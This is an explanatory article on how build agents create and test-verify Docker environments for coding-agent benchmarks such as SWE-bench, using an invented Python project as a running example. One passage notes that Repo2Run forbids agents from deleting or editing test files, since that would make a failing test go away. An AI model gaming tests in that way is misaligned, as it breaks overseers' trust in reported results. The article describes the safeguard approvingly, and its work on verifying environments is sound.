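# Building and verifying execution environments for software repositories, and what this means for coding-agent benchmarks

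## What a test-verified environment is

An execution environment is the full software state a program runs in: the operating system, the programming language version, the installed packages, the files and the settings. Software developers build these environments for their own work, and since 2023 AI researchers have also built them in large numbers to grade coding agents. Coding agents are language-model systems that are given a description of a bug or missing feature and edit a project's code to fix or add it. The grader puts the agent's edit into an environment and runs the project's tests there. If the environment lacks a package, or the test command runs the wrong tests, the grade can be wrong no matter how good the edit is.

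A test-verified environment is one in which the tests fail on the code with the bug and pass on the code with the project's own fix. Researchers, or a program of theirs, run the tests on both versions and keep the environment only if they get both results. Getting an old version of a real project to pass this check can take a lot of work.

### Why source code does not run by itself

`tidebook` is an invented Python project that reads water heights from tide gauges and saves them in a database. Its code is kept in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of every earlier version. Each saved version is called a commit, and this example uses one from March 2022. Anyone can download that commit in a second, but running it is harder.

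The language version comes first. `tidebook` loads its gauge settings through `imp`, a standard module that was removed in Python 3.12 in 2023. On that version or later, the program stops when it tries to import `imp`.

The environment also needs the two packages listed in `requirements.txt`, which are `psycopg2`, which connects to PostgreSQL databases, and `pytest`, which runs tests. The list gives no version numbers, so the installer fetches recent versions that did not exist in March 2022. Packages also depend on other packages, which a project's own list does not show. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) examines what happens when small projects written by language models are run. One machine-learning project declared three packages, needed a fourth, and loaded 52 when it ran. The declared packages had pulled in nearly all of the others, as they would in a project written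 by a person.

Installing `psycopg2` means compiling the part of it written in C, which requires a C compiler and the development files of PostgreSQL's client library. Python's installer supplies neither. One of the project's tests saves a reading and loads it back, so a PostgreSQL server must also be running. `tidebook` reads its database name from a setting, `TIDEBOOK_DB`, which exists on the original developer's laptop but is not mentioned in the repository.

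The everyday form of this problem is code that works on one machine and fails on another. *What is a container?*, a guide from the container software company Docker, presents containers as the remedy. A container is an ordinary process that runs in isolation, with its own files and its own view of the system. It gets those files from an image, a stored package of everything the process needs at the start: operating system files, language, dependencies, code and settings. An image never changes once built. Whatever a container writes goes into a separate thin layer, which is deleted with the container.

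A benchmark can start a fresh container from the same image for every edit it grades, so nothing one agent did can carry over into the next agent's run. Each container starts in about a second because it shares the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system) instead of booting a system of its own.

The recipe for an image is a text file, the Dockerfile. One for `tidebook` could look like this:

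```dockerfile
FROM python:3.10-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y gcc libpq-dev postgresql
WORKDIR /tidebook
COPY . .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
ENV TIDEBOOK_DB="dbname=postgres"
```

The `FROM` line sets the base image, here a small Linux system with Python 3.10, which still has `imp`. Each `RUN` line executes commands and stores the result as a new layer. These commands install the compiler, client library and database server first, and the Python packages later. `COPY` brings in the repository's files, and `ENV` supplies the missing setting. Docker's *What is an image?* notes that starting from an existing Python image lets the builder focus on the application rather than Python itself.

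The Dockerfile cannot store a running program. The image contains the PostgreSQL server only as files on disk, so something has to start it in each new container before the tests run.

The tests themselves are short functions that call the project's code and compare the result with an expected value:

```python
def test_metres():
    assert parse_height("1.42 m") == 1.42
```

The test runner, `pytest`, first imports the test file and lists its functions, a step called test collection. It then runs them one by one and prints whether each passed or failed. The March 2022 commit has three tests, all in `tests/test_tidebook.py`. Besides `test_metres`, the file has `test_feet`, which checks that `"4.7 ft"` is converted to metres, and `test_save`, which needs the database.

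### One task, from issue to verdict

The usual form of a coding-agent task comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub. Each task is built from a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project. *SWE-bench* uses only pull requests that the project accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed test files. The last requirement matters most for grading, because it suggests that the developer who fixed the problem also wrote a test for it.

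Suppose that `tidebook` received such a pull request. A user had opened an issue: "Heights below datum lose their minus sign. `parse_height("-0.30 m")` returns 0.3." (The datum is the gauge's zero level.) A maintainer then changed one line of the parsing code and added a test:

```python
def test_below_datum():
    assert parse_height("-0.30 m") == -0.30
```

To turn this into a task, SWE-bench splits the pull request into two patches, which are text files that list the lines to add and remove. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path go into the test patch. All other changes go into the reference patch, which is the project's own accepted fix and which SWE-bench calls the gold patch.

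The coding agent receives the text of the issue and the repository at the base commit, the version the maintainer's change was built on. The builders leave out comments written after work on the pull request had begun, because these could reveal the solution. The agent does not see the new test either, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains in announcing a version of the benchmark that software developers had screened by hand.

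The agent explores the code, edits it, and submits its changes as a candidate patch. The evaluation harness is the program that then starts the environment and produces the verdict. In the original procedure, the harness resets the repository to the base commit, activates the environment, installs the project, applies the test patch, applies the candidate patch, and runs the test files that the test patch touched. A repository-specific result parser then converts the printed output into a pass or fail for each test.

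The builders have already determined which results to require by applying the test patch to the old commit and running the tests before and after applying the reference patch. For `tidebook`, `test_below_datum` fails in the first run and the other three tests pass. In the second run, all four pass. Because `test_below_datum` fails before the reference patch and passes after it, it is called a fail-to-pass test, and it checks the behaviour that the issue asks for. The other three are pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times and detect new breakage. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

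A candidate patch resolves the task if every test in both groups passes, even if it doesn't resemble the reference patch. An agent could resolve this task by allowing an optional minus sign in the pattern that recognises numbers, as the maintainer did, or by rewriting the whole function. If the agent instead deletes the letter "m" from the text and converts the rest to a number, the patch handles `"-0.30 m"` correctly and the fail-to-pass test passes. But the patch crashes on `"4.7 ft"`, so `test_feet` fails and the task counts as unresolved.

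Jimenez and colleagues also treat a missing result as a failure. If the parsed output has no result for `test_save`, because the run broke off early or the parser did not recognise the line, the candidate patch fails just as if the test had failed. This is a sensible defence against patches that stop tests from running, but it also means a fault in the environment can look exactly like a fault in the patch.

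SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, which documents the current harness, divides the outcomes into finer categories. "Unresolved" means that the tests ran and did not all pass. "Error" means that the harness produced no result, usually because the patch did not apply, the container did not start or the run took too long. The harness also counts likely infrastructure failures and cases where either the patch or the environment might have caused the failure. These two counts are for information only and the tasks stay in the total, so a coding agent gets no credit for a task that a broken environment made unsolvable.

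The harness now runs in Docker, with images stacked in three levels. A base image holds the language and tools, an environment image adds one repository's dependencies, and an instance image adds whatever a single task needs. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* also describes an option to submit the reference patches in place of an agent's work. These patches should all pass, so a failure suggests a problem with the environment or the tests.

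### The two conditions

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MEnvAgent*, a system that builds environments automatically for ten programming languages, put all this into a compact notation. Construction has to find three things: a base image B, a build script P and a test configuration T. The environment S is what results from running the script on the base image:

S = δ(B, P)

δ (delta) stands for executing commands: it takes a system state and a sequence of commands and gives the resulting state. In the Dockerfile above, B is `python:3.10-slim` and P is the rest. T covers all the testing steps: applying the test patch, starting the database server, and running `pytest` on `tests/test_tidebook.py` under a user account that has permission to open the database. Guo and colleagues adapted the notation from an earlier system, Repo2Run. Their main addition is T, because earlier work took the test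 command as given, and no single command works across ten languages.

A second function, ε (epsilon), gives the test result for a repository state R:

ε(R, S, T) = 0 if all tests in T pass, and 1 otherwise

Zero for success looks odd at first, but it follows the convention of Unix commands, which return zero when all went well. If R is the repository at the old commit and R_fix is the same repository with the reference patch, then the two conditions are:

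- Executability: ε(R_fix, S, T) = 0. With the reference patch, all the tests pass.
- Validity: ε(R, S, T) = 1 and ε(R_fix, S, T) = 0. In addition, at least one test fails without the reference patch.

In `tidebook`, the Dockerfile and test configuration described above satisfy both. The following table compares them with three versions that each contain one mistake.

| Mistake | Tests on R | Tests on R_fix | ε for R | ε for R_fix | Result |
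|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | `test_below_datum` fails, three pass | All four pass | 1 | 0 | Valid |
| B has Python 3.12 | Collection fails, no test runs | Collection fails, no test runs | 1 | 1 | Not executable |
| T does not start the database server | `test_below_datum` and `test_save` fail | `test_save` fails | 1 | 1 | Not executable |
| T omits the test patch | The three old tests pass | The three old tests pass | 0 | 0 | Executable, not valid |

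The run on the buggy code gives ε = 1 in the first three rows, although only one of these environments works. A failing test proves very little by itself, since an empty machine would also fail every test. The run with the reference patch separates the first row from the next two. If all the tests pass in that run, Python, the packages, the compiler's output and the database must be good enough for at least these tests.

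The last row shows why executability is not enough. Every test in T runs and passes, even on the unfixed code, so the harness would mark any harmless patch as a solution, including one that adds a blank line to the documentation. A builder who checked only the fixed code would miss this problem. Some construction projects require less than either condition, for instance only that the build finishes without an error.

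One limit of the notation is that ε reduces a whole test run to one digit, so whether an environment counts as executable can depend on how test results are combined as well as on the environment itself. Suppose `tidebook` had a fifth test that downloads sample data from a website that has since closed. The test would fail both before and after the reference patch, so ε(R_fix, S, T) = 1 and the environment would count as not executable, unless T leaves that test out. SWE-bench would accept the same environment because it compares results test by test and ignores tests that fail both times.

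The single digit also doesn't show why a test failed. Suppose the maintainer had put the fix into a new function, `parse_signed_height`, and the new test imported it by name. The import would fail on the old commit and succeed with the reference patch, so the task would meet both conditions, but no agent could be expected to guess the name from the issue. Jimenez and colleagues therefore search the log of the first run for import errors and missing attributes, and discard the tasks where they find any.

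The other limit is that Guo and colleagues define δ as deterministic, meaning the same B and P always give the same S. This is only approximately true for the `tidebook` Dockerfile, because two of its lines download software from the internet, and what they download can change from day to day.

### Old commits without a record

The maintainer of `tidebook` had a working environment on a laptop in March 2022 but kept no copy of it. Most tasks also start without a copy of the original environment. They refer to a commit that is months or years old, whose developers wrote down some of what it needed and either remembered the rest or had it on their machines.

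Even complete build instructions can stop working over time. *RELAY* (Nourry and Higo, 2026) tried to rebuild 14,159 historical cases from OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs open-source programs on generated inputs to find crashes. Every case had built successfully at the time, every project had a Dockerfile and a build script on file, and the reconstruction pipeline already corrected some of the common problems. Still, 69.7% of the cases failed reconstruction or verification. The source code had not changed, but base images had been retired, package archives had dropped old versions and download addresses had stopped working. The figure does not carry over directly to SWE-bench-style tasks, because OSS-Fuzz projects are not a sample of ordinary repositories and the check was fairly demanding, requiring each rebuilt program to reproduce the historical crash. However, SWE-bench-style tasks mostly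 begin without the recorded build files that were available for the OSS-Fuzz cases.

Researchers built the environments for the first benchmarks by hand. A separate environment for each task would have been the most reliable choice but far too much work, and one per repository broke on older versions, so Jimenez and colleagues built one per release version. For each release, they read the project's documentation and source code to work out the Python version, the dependencies and the installation command. Even so, only 2,294 of 11,407 candidates passed the stage that required the code to install, the tests to run and at least one test to change from fail to pass. Not all of these losses were due to environments, since the same stage also removed tasks without a fail-to-pass test and tasks with unguessable names.

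Manual configuration did not scale much further. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 tasks with working environments, from 11 repositories, and 64,689 issues without them, from 358 repositories. *SWE-rebench* (2025), an early attempt to automate configuration, reports that both SWE-bench and SWE-Gym were configured manually. Benchmarks that moved beyond Python, such as Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, also relied on manual configuration. The raw material is far more plentiful. After filtering for popular projects and clear issues, Guo and colleagues still had 213,766 pairs of issues and pull requests from 8,000 repositories.

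Training made these leftovers valuable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from a reward for each attempt, and a test-verified environment can supply that reward without a human judge. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) defines a training task as a description, an executable environment and a set of tests, which is the same unit a benchmark uses. It counts a patch as correct if and only if the patch passes all the tests. The team built more than 100,000 such environments in 12 languages. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report building 807,693 environments from over 52,000 repositories and using them in training Alibaba's Qwen models.

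In a benchmark, a faulty environment makes a coding agent fail one task, but in training it may lead to correct patches going unrewarded, or useless ones being rewarded, on every attempt. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that, as a precaution, the model's developers ran each finished task once more through the same submission and grading path that training would use, applying the patch in a separate environment, to check that the task still worked.

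Hundreds of thousands of build scripts are too many for a team to write by hand, so the recent collections come from build agents. These are language-model systems that read a repository, choose B, write P and T, run the tests, and try again when something fails.

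## How the base image and build script are produced

Methods for producing the base image B and the build script P differ mainly in how much they use feedback from running commands. The oldest tools ran no commands before delivering a result. Later systems run a complete script and revise it if it fails, and many build agents now run commands one at a time in a live container and read each response. This feedback lets the agents fix problems that no file in the repository mentions, but collecting it takes time, and the agent's changes to the container must still be turned into a script.

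### Inferring packages from import statements

The tool pipreqs reads the import statements in a project's Python files and writes a `requirements.txt` from them. It uses no language model and runs no tests. For `tidebook`, it would list `psycopg2` but miss `pytest`, because the test file contains only plain functions and doesn't import it. It would also miss the C compiler, the PostgreSQL server and the `TIDEBOOK_DB` setting, which don't appear in import statements.

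The name in an import statement can also differ from the name of the package to install, as with `import yaml`, which needs PyYAML. DockerizeMe, an older research tool, uses a knowledge base of packages from PyPI, Python's public package index, to generate a fixed configuration. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) points out that the tool cannot correct a wrongly chosen dependency.

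In *Repo2Run*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of inference fails. They ran pipreqs on 420 Python repositories from 2024 and put each resulting list of packages into a Dockerfile. For 30 repositories, pipreqs produced no list, for example because a file had a syntax error. For another 265, pip could not install the list, mostly because the package versions conflicted. The other 125 Dockerfiles built, but `pytest` could load the tests in only 25 of them.

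The same experiment tested a language model that read each project's README and wrote a Dockerfile in one go. This did better, with 200 Dockerfiles that built and 93 with loadable tests. But the model got no feedback from running its Dockerfile, so a single wrong package name was enough to break it.

### Writing a recipe and revising it

A simple way to add feedback is to run the script, show the model the error, and ask for a new script. *SWE-rebench* does this in three steps. A language model first gets the list of files in the repository and picks at most ten that probably contain installation instructions. It then reads up to 100,000 characters of those files and writes a recipe in a fixed format. For `tidebook`, the recipe could look like this:

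```json
{
  "python": "3.9",
  "pre_install": [],
  "packages": "requirements.txt",
  "reqs_path": ["requirements.txt"],
  "test_cmd": "pytest tests/test_tidebook.py"
}
```

An ordinary program turns the recipe into commands. It starts from a standard container that already has a C compiler, runs the `pre_install` commands, creates an environment with the requested Python version, installs the packages and runs the tests. The model therefore chooses the Python version but not the base image.

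This first recipe fails because pip can't compile `psycopg2` without `pg_config`, a program that comes with PostgreSQL's development files. In the third step, the model gets the project files again, along with the failed recipe and the last relevant lines of the log. It explains the cause in under 100 words and returns a complete new recipe, this time with `apt-get install -y libpq-dev` under `pre_install`.

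One published example, a recipe for a plug-in to the Python code checker flake8, shows how much guessing goes into a first attempt. The project's files allowed any Python version from 3.6 up, so the model chose 3.9 as a safe middle option. It also added `pytest`, which the project needed but didn't declare.

SetUpAgent, the system presented in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025), uses a similar loop but takes more account of the code's age. A language model extracts the installation and test commands from the README, the contributor guide, linked web pages and the configuration for continuous integration, the service that reinstalls and tests a project after every change. SetUpAgent then makes the Python installer ignore every package version released after the issue was opened. For `tidebook`, the installer would choose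 among the package versions that existed in March 2022, much as it did on the maintainer's laptop. The cutoff applies only to Python packages, so system packages such as `libpq-dev` still come in whatever version the base image's archive offers.

SetUpAgent runs the commands in a clean container. If the installation fails, the model proposes a change to the commands. If the installation works but tests fail, the model classifies the cause as a wrong test command, a wrong installation or a bug in the project. Only the first two require changing the commands. SetUpAgent stops after four rounds and then applies a final check to the test results.

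Both systems start every attempt from a clean container, so the script that finally works is already complete. But an installation usually stops at its first error, so each round tends to uncover one problem, and the next round repeats all the earlier steps before reaching another. The model also works from an excerpt of the log and cannot look inside the container to see which file is missing.

Recipes can still be the better choice for large collections. *SWE-rebench* compared its recipes with an interactive agent on 18 SWE-bench tasks. With three recipes per task, the recipe method configured eight tasks. One run of the agent also configured eight but used far more computing resources. With ten recipes per task, the recipe method configured nine. Eighteen tasks are too few for a firm ranking, and some of the failures came from the result parser.

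### One agent in a shell

An interactive build agent works in a cycle that researchers call ReAct, for "reasoning and acting". The language model thinks about the current state, issues one command, reads the output and thinks again. In a fresh container with Python 3.10, a session on `tidebook` might run as follows:

```text
pip install -r requirements.txt                  fails: pg_config not found
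apt-get update && apt-get install -y libpq-dev   works
pip install -r requirements.txt                  fails: gcc not found
apt-get install -y gcc                           works
pip install -r requirements.txt                  works
pytest                                           test_save fails: no database
```

Each repair takes one command and leaves everything that already works in place. The agent can also investigate before it acts, for example by searching the repository for `TIDEBOOK_DB`.

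*Repo2Run* lets the agent inspect files and installed packages, install dependencies, run tests, edit code and execute any shell command inside the container. The agent may not change or delete the project's test files, since that would be an easy way to get rid of a failing test. A controlling program outside the container shortens long outputs to their beginning and end so that the model does not receive too much text.

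The agent can also ask the controlling program for another base image. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the tests could not import `StrEnum`, a class added to Python's standard library in version 3.11, so the agent switched from the default Python 3.10 to 3.11. Switching images discards all the work so far, because the packages were installed in the old image.

When Hu and colleagues removed these specialised actions and left the agent with only shell commands, the share of repositories with loadable tests dropped from 86.0% to 41.7%. All these runs used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a current model might need less help.

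*You Name It, I Run It* (2024) presents ExecutionAgent, an agent that handles projects in many programming languages. It first asks a language model for current guidelines on building and testing that kind of project, which the paper calls meta-prompting. On average, it took 74 minutes per project and cost $0.16 in language model fees. The time is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Vergopoulos and colleagues reported that ExecutionAgent was 60 times slower than SetUpAgent and estimated that it would have needed over four months to produce one of their benchmarks. ExecutionAgent is also designed for a project's current state, whereas a benchmark needs old commits.

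RepoLaunch, the tool behind the benchmark SWE-bench-Live, also produces a command for rebuilding the repository after a coding agent edits it. *RepoLaunch* (2026) divides the work into preparation, build and management. The management stage produces the rebuild command, which installs changed dependencies and recompiles the project, along with the test command and the result parser. Without the rebuild command, a coding agent could fix a bug in a C file and the tests would still run the old compiled program. Guo and colleagues describe the SWE-bench-Live method as a single agent in a shell session, while the later RepoLaunch paper presents a workflow of several agents.

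A single agent typically gets into trouble when its session grows long. It reads documentation, tries commands and collects error messages in one growing text, and may end up repeating itself. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a *Repo2Run* session on fhempy, a Python extension for home automation. The project uses Poetry, which installs the exact package versions listed in a lock file. Poetry reported a conflict, and the agent retried similar commands before falling back on pip. Pip ignored the lock file and installed other versions, which caused further errors.

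### Several agents in a loop

Another design divides the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and a limited set of inputs. SWE-Builder, the construction part of a system called SWE-Factory, has separate agents for analysing the repository, constructing the environment, interpreting errors and validating the result, according to *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026). MEnvAgent has a similar division of labour, and Guo and colleagues give its loop in full. Slightly simplified, it is:

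```text
feedback = none
repeat up to 5 times:

    # planning
    summary = analyse_repository(R)
    B, P    = plan_setup(summary, feedback)
    T       = plan_tests(summary, P, feedback)

    # execution
    S, succeeded, log = run_setup(B, P)
    if not succeeded:
        feedback = log
        go to the next attempt

    # verification
    passed, diagnosis = run_tests(R_fix, S, T)
    if passed:
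        return S        # a last check: do the tests fail on R?
    feedback = diagnosis

give up
```

Each function stands for an agent:

| Agent | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Repository analysis | File tree, configuration files, documentation | Summary with language, build system and dependencies |
| Environment setup | Summary, feedback from the last attempt | Base image B and build script P |
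| Test configuration | Summary, P, feedback from the last attempt | Test script T |
| Environment execution | B and P | Container S, or the log of a failed setup |
| Verification | S and T | Pass or fail, and a diagnosis after a failure |

The test configuration agent gets the script P because the test command T has to match what P installs. If P installs `pytest` in a separate Python environment, T has to activate that environment first.

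The loop has two repair cycles. In the short cycle, the execution agent reads the output while P is running and can change commands immediately, for example to add a missing package. If the installation still hasn't finished after several tries, the attempt ends and the log goes back to the planning agents. The long cycle begins when the installation has finished but the tests fail. The verification agent then decides whether the environment or the test command is at fault, and its diagnosis goes into the next round of planning.

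Suppose the setup agent chooses Python 3.12 for `tidebook`. The execution agent fixes the missing `pg_config` in the short cycle by installing `libpq-dev`. The installation finishes, but `pytest` stops at `import imp`. The verification agent attributes this to the environment and advises a Python version below 3.12. In the second attempt, the setup agent follows this advice and chooses `python:3.10-slim`. The tests now load, but `test_save` fails because nothing has started the database server. The verification agent attributes this failure to the test configuration, so the test configuration agent adds a line to T that starts the server, and the third attempt passes.

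Guo and colleagues show a diagnosis from the repository of Home Assistant, a home automation program. The tests had stopped because Python could not find the `pyrainbird` module. The verification agent returned a short record with an error category, `dependency_error`, and instructions to activate the right Python environment and install the package there. In this case, MEnvAgent was adapting an older environment, a shortcut it tries before the loop above. The same agent writes the diagnoses in the shortcut and the loop.

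With a short diagnosis, the planning agents don't have to read thousands of lines of log, but they depend on the diagnosis being right. If the verification agent attributes a failure to the test command when the real cause is a missing library, the next attempt will probably change the wrong file. In the published algorithm, each new piece of feedback also replaces the previous one, so the third plan can repeat a mistake that the second had corrected.

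Dividing the work among several agents seems to save money. With the language model Kimi-K2, an average Python task cost $0.82 with the single-agent SWE-bench-Live method, $0.38 with Repo2Run, $0.11 with MEnvAgent and $0.08 with SWE-Factory. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher costs to unplanned exploration by the single agents.

### Why dependencies go missing

Most of the errors in these examples come from dependencies missing from the environment. The simplest case is an undeclared package, which a developer installed but never added to `requirements.txt`. The tests still pass on that developer's machine because the package is already there.

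System libraries are harder to find because Python's dependency files have no standard place for them. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark that goes beyond fixing single bugs, notes that compilers and libraries are often absent from a repository's dependency files. The build agent has to infer them from error messages, which usually name a missing file or program rather than the package to install. For example, the program `pg_config` comes from the package `libpq-dev` on Debian and Ubuntu, but the package has other names on other Linux distributions. Guo and colleagues attribute 8% of MEnvAgent's failures on C++ projects to missing system libraries, which were missing partly because the agent could not match an error to the correct package name.

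A version conflict arises when two packages need different versions of the same library, for example when package X requires version 1 and package Y requires version 2. No installation order satisfies both, so the agent has to find an older Y or a newer X. Installing both in one pip command fails. If the agent installs X first and Y in a later command, pip may replace the library, print a warning and still report success. *Repo2Run* therefore collects requested packages in a waiting list and resolves conflicts before installing the packages.

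Error messages are a poor guide to all this, because the same message can have several causes. Zhou and colleagues give Python's `ModuleNotFoundError` as an example, which can result from a missing Python package or from a missing system library. There are further possibilities:

| Message | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No module named `psycopg2` | Nobody has installed the package | Install it with pip |
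| No module named `psycopg2` | Pip installed it for another Python on the same machine | Run the tests with the right Python |
| No module named `tkinter` | Debian and Ubuntu ship this part of Python as a separate system package | Install `python3-tk` with apt-get |
| No module named `imp` | The Python version is too new | Change the base image |
| No module named `tidebook` | The tests run from the wrong folder | Change the test command |

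An agent that responds to every such message by running `pip install` with the module's name will be right only in the first row. In the last row, if PyPI has an unrelated package called `tidebook`, pip installs it and the message disappears, but the tests now import that package's code.

The repairs in the table also affect different parts of the configuration. Two change P, one changes B, and two change how the tests run, which is part of T. This is why SetUpAgent and MEnvAgent both have a model diagnose the cause before they change anything.

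### Undoing bad commands

An agent that experiments in a live container will sometimes run a command that makes things worse. Even a command that fails can change the system before it stops. Suppose that the agent runs this on `tidebook`:

```bash
apt-get install -y gcc libpq-dev && pip install -r requirements-dev.txt
```

The first half of the command installs the compiler and the PostgreSQL files. The second half fails because the repository has no `requirements-dev.txt`, so the whole command reports failure. The agent then runs `pip install -r requirements.txt`, which now works because of what the first half installed.

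Hu and colleagues say that a command has "polluted" the environment when it fails but leaves changes behind, such as an installed compiler. This becomes a problem when the agent's work has to go into a Dockerfile. If the Dockerfile includes the failed command, the build stops there. If it leaves the command out, the compiler is missing and the next line fails.

*Repo2Run* avoids this by restoring the container after each failure. Before a command runs, the controlling program saves the container's current files as an image with `docker commit`. If the command fails, returning a nonzero exit code, the program discards the container and continues from the saved image, so only successful commands can affect the final container. Commands that only display information, such as `cat`, are exempt. In the example, the compiler would disappear again, the next pip command would fail, and the agent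 would have to install the compiler in a command that succeeds.

Rollback had a modest benefit. All 420 generated Dockerfiles built with it, and 13 failed to build when Hu and colleagues turned it off.

The exit code is only a rough sign of trouble, because a command can succeed and still be a mistake. Consider a repository that needs the numerical library numpy and `tidefit`, an invented older package whose developers compiled it for numpy 1:

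```text
snapshot A
    install the newest numpy, version 2             exit code 0
snapshot B
    install tidefit                                 exit code 0
snapshot C
    upgrade three other packages to suit numpy 2    exit code 0
    run the tests                                   tidefit crashes on import
```

Pip accepts the combination because `tidefit` does not exclude numpy 2, which did not exist when its developers wrote their list of requirements. The first command introduces the mistake, but the error appears only when the fourth runs. *Repo2Run* then returns the container to its state just before the failed test run, which still contains numpy 2. The agent could install numpy 1 over it, but then the three upgraded packages may stop working. Uninstalling those packages does not restore the versions they replaced. The agent can only add more repairs on top of the old ones or start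 again from a base image.

SetupX, Zhou and colleagues' system, can go back part of the way. It keeps its snapshots in a stack, with the most recent on top, and adds one each time it tries a stored repair. If the repair fails, SetupX restores that snapshot. The agent also has a rollback action that removes any number of snapshots from the top and restores an earlier state. In the example, it could return to snapshot A in one step, install numpy 1 and continue. It would lose everything it did after A, including work unrelated to numpy.

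In *Repo2Run*, a fixed rule triggers the rollback, whereas in SetupX the language model has to detect that its whole approach has failed and identify how far back the cause lies, and it can get both wrong. Zhou and colleagues report no experiment that removes only the snapshot stack, so it is unclear how much the stack contributes to SetupX's performance.

Like any image, a snapshot holds no running programs, so after a rollback on `tidebook` the agent must start the PostgreSQL server again.

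### Remembering earlier repairs

The missing `pg_config` is a problem in many Python projects, and the agents described so far would solve it from scratch each time. SetupX stores repairs that worked in other repositories. Each entry, which Zhou and colleagues call an XPU ("experience unit"), contains the signs of a problem, advice in plain language, a list of executable steps and a record of past use.

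SetupX's sample entry covers the kind of Poetry conflict that the agent could not resolve in fhempy. One listed sign of the conflict is the phrase "version solving failed". The advice is to keep using Poetry instead of falling back on pip. The steps are to inspect two configuration files and run Poetry's installation command. SetupX had recommended the entry 63 times, with 37 successes, 15 failures and 11 cases without a clear result.

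When an error occurs, a separate retrieval agent searches the store for entries that resemble the current situation. It ranks them by a score:

score = similarity × (1 + success rate) × boost

Similarity measures how close the texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of recommendations. For entries with at least five recommendations, the boost is 1.5 if the success rate is at least 0.2 and 0.6 if it is below 0.1. All other entries get a boost of 1. A language model then reads the ten best entries and passes at most three to the main agent.

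The formula strongly favours entries with a track record. The Poetry entry has a success rate of 37/63, or about 0.59, so its score is about 2.4 times its similarity. A new entry scores at most 1, even if it fits the error perfectly. The Poetry entry therefore ranks above any new entry whenever its similarity exceeds 0.42. The language model can still choose the new entry if it is among the ten best.

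SetupX delays updating the records because a repair's effect may not be visible immediately. The next time the agent needs advice, a language model looks at up to five of the steps that followed the last recommendation and decides whether it helped. This would be enough to catch the mistake in the numpy example. But if a conflict surfaced ten steps later, the faulty repair would still be recorded as a success.

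SetupX passed its own final audit on 92 of 100 Python repositories with the store and 82 without it. Zhou and colleagues had removed all entries that came from the 100 test repositories, so the gain reflects knowledge carried over from other projects. When they mixed 1,770 misleading entries into the 600 real ones, SetupX passed on 88 repositories. That fell to 81, about the same as with no store, when SetupX used the three highest-ranked entries directly instead of letting the language model choose.

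*BootstrapAgent* (2026) applies the idea to a single repository by saving the setup it has found, with checks and known repairs, in a form that later agents can replay. In DockSmith, the experience is in the model itself, which was trained specifically to build environments.

### From a session to a Dockerfile

A successful session produces one working container. A benchmark needs a build script that reproduces that environment on other machines, so the agent's commands have to be converted into a Dockerfile.

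*Repo2Run* does this with fixed rules and no language model. The controlling program goes through the successful commands in order and translates each of them:

| In the session | In the Dockerfile |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses a base image | `FROM`; a later change of image deletes all the lines after it |
| The agent sets a variable with `export` | `ENV` |
| The agent edits a file | `COPY` brings in the edit and the program that applies it |
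| The agent installs a package | `RUN`, with the exact version that pip or apt-get chose |
| The agent runs another command that changes the system | `RUN` |

The rule for environment variables is necessary because each `RUN` line in a Dockerfile starts a new shell. A variable set with `RUN export TIDEBOOK_DB="dbname=postgres"` would be gone by the next line. Recording exact package versions also matters because a plain `pip install numpy` could install a different version a year later.

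Other systems use a language model to translate the command history into a Dockerfile. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), the builder agent collects every command it ran, and a model writes the Dockerfile from them. When Hu and colleagues tried this with their 2024 model, only 82 of 420 Dockerfiles built, because the model did not follow the history closely enough. Newer models may well follow it more closely, and a model can leave out unnecessary commands and combine steps, which fixed rules do not do.

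However the Dockerfile is produced, the only proof that it works is to build it in a fresh environment and run the tests there. The agent's container may contain things that the command history does not fully account for, such as a cached download, a running program or a file that a test created. In the `tidebook` session, for example, the agent ran `service postgresql start`, and `test_save` then passed. The same command, copied faithfully into the Dockerfile as a `RUN` line, starts the server during the build, but Docker stops the server when that line finishes. The image builds without an error, but `test_save` fails in every container made from it.

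A successful build is therefore not enough. *Repo2Run* rebuilds the Dockerfile and checks that `pytest` can load the tests, but this would miss the stopped server because loading `test_save` does not open the database. *BeyondSWE* is stricter. Its agent starts from a plain Ubuntu container and works until the existing tests run. The successful commands then go into a Dockerfile, and the pipeline builds the image and runs the relevant tests five times.

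The rebuild should also ignore Docker's cache. Docker normally reuses the stored result of any line that has not changed, so a build on the same machine can succeed even if a download URL in the file no longer works.

Some systems avoid the translation by writing the Dockerfile from the beginning. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), the builder drafts a Dockerfile and a test script, builds the image, runs the script and revises both files after a failure. As with the recipes of *SWE-rebench*, the version that passes needs no further conversion, and each attempt takes longer than running a single command in a live container. SetupX also accepts the agent's container, saved as an image with `docker commit`. This avoids the translation too, but the image comes without a script that could rebuild it.

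## How the test command and result parser are chosen

Once everything a project needs is installed, the test configuration T still has to start the tests correctly, and a result parser or a simpler rule has to turn the outcome into a pass or fail. A mistake in either can make a working environment look broken, or the reverse.

### One command for every project

The simplest T is a fixed command that a tool runs on every project, such as `pytest` from the top folder of the repository. Many projects need something else:

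| The project needs | What the fixed command does | A command that works |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test runner | `pytest` skips the runner's preparations | `python tests/runtests.py` |
| An environment variable | `pytest` runs, but tests that read the variable fail | `TIDEBOOK_DB="dbname=postgres" pytest` |
| A running service | `pytest` runs, but `test_save` cannot connect | `service postgresql start && pytest` |
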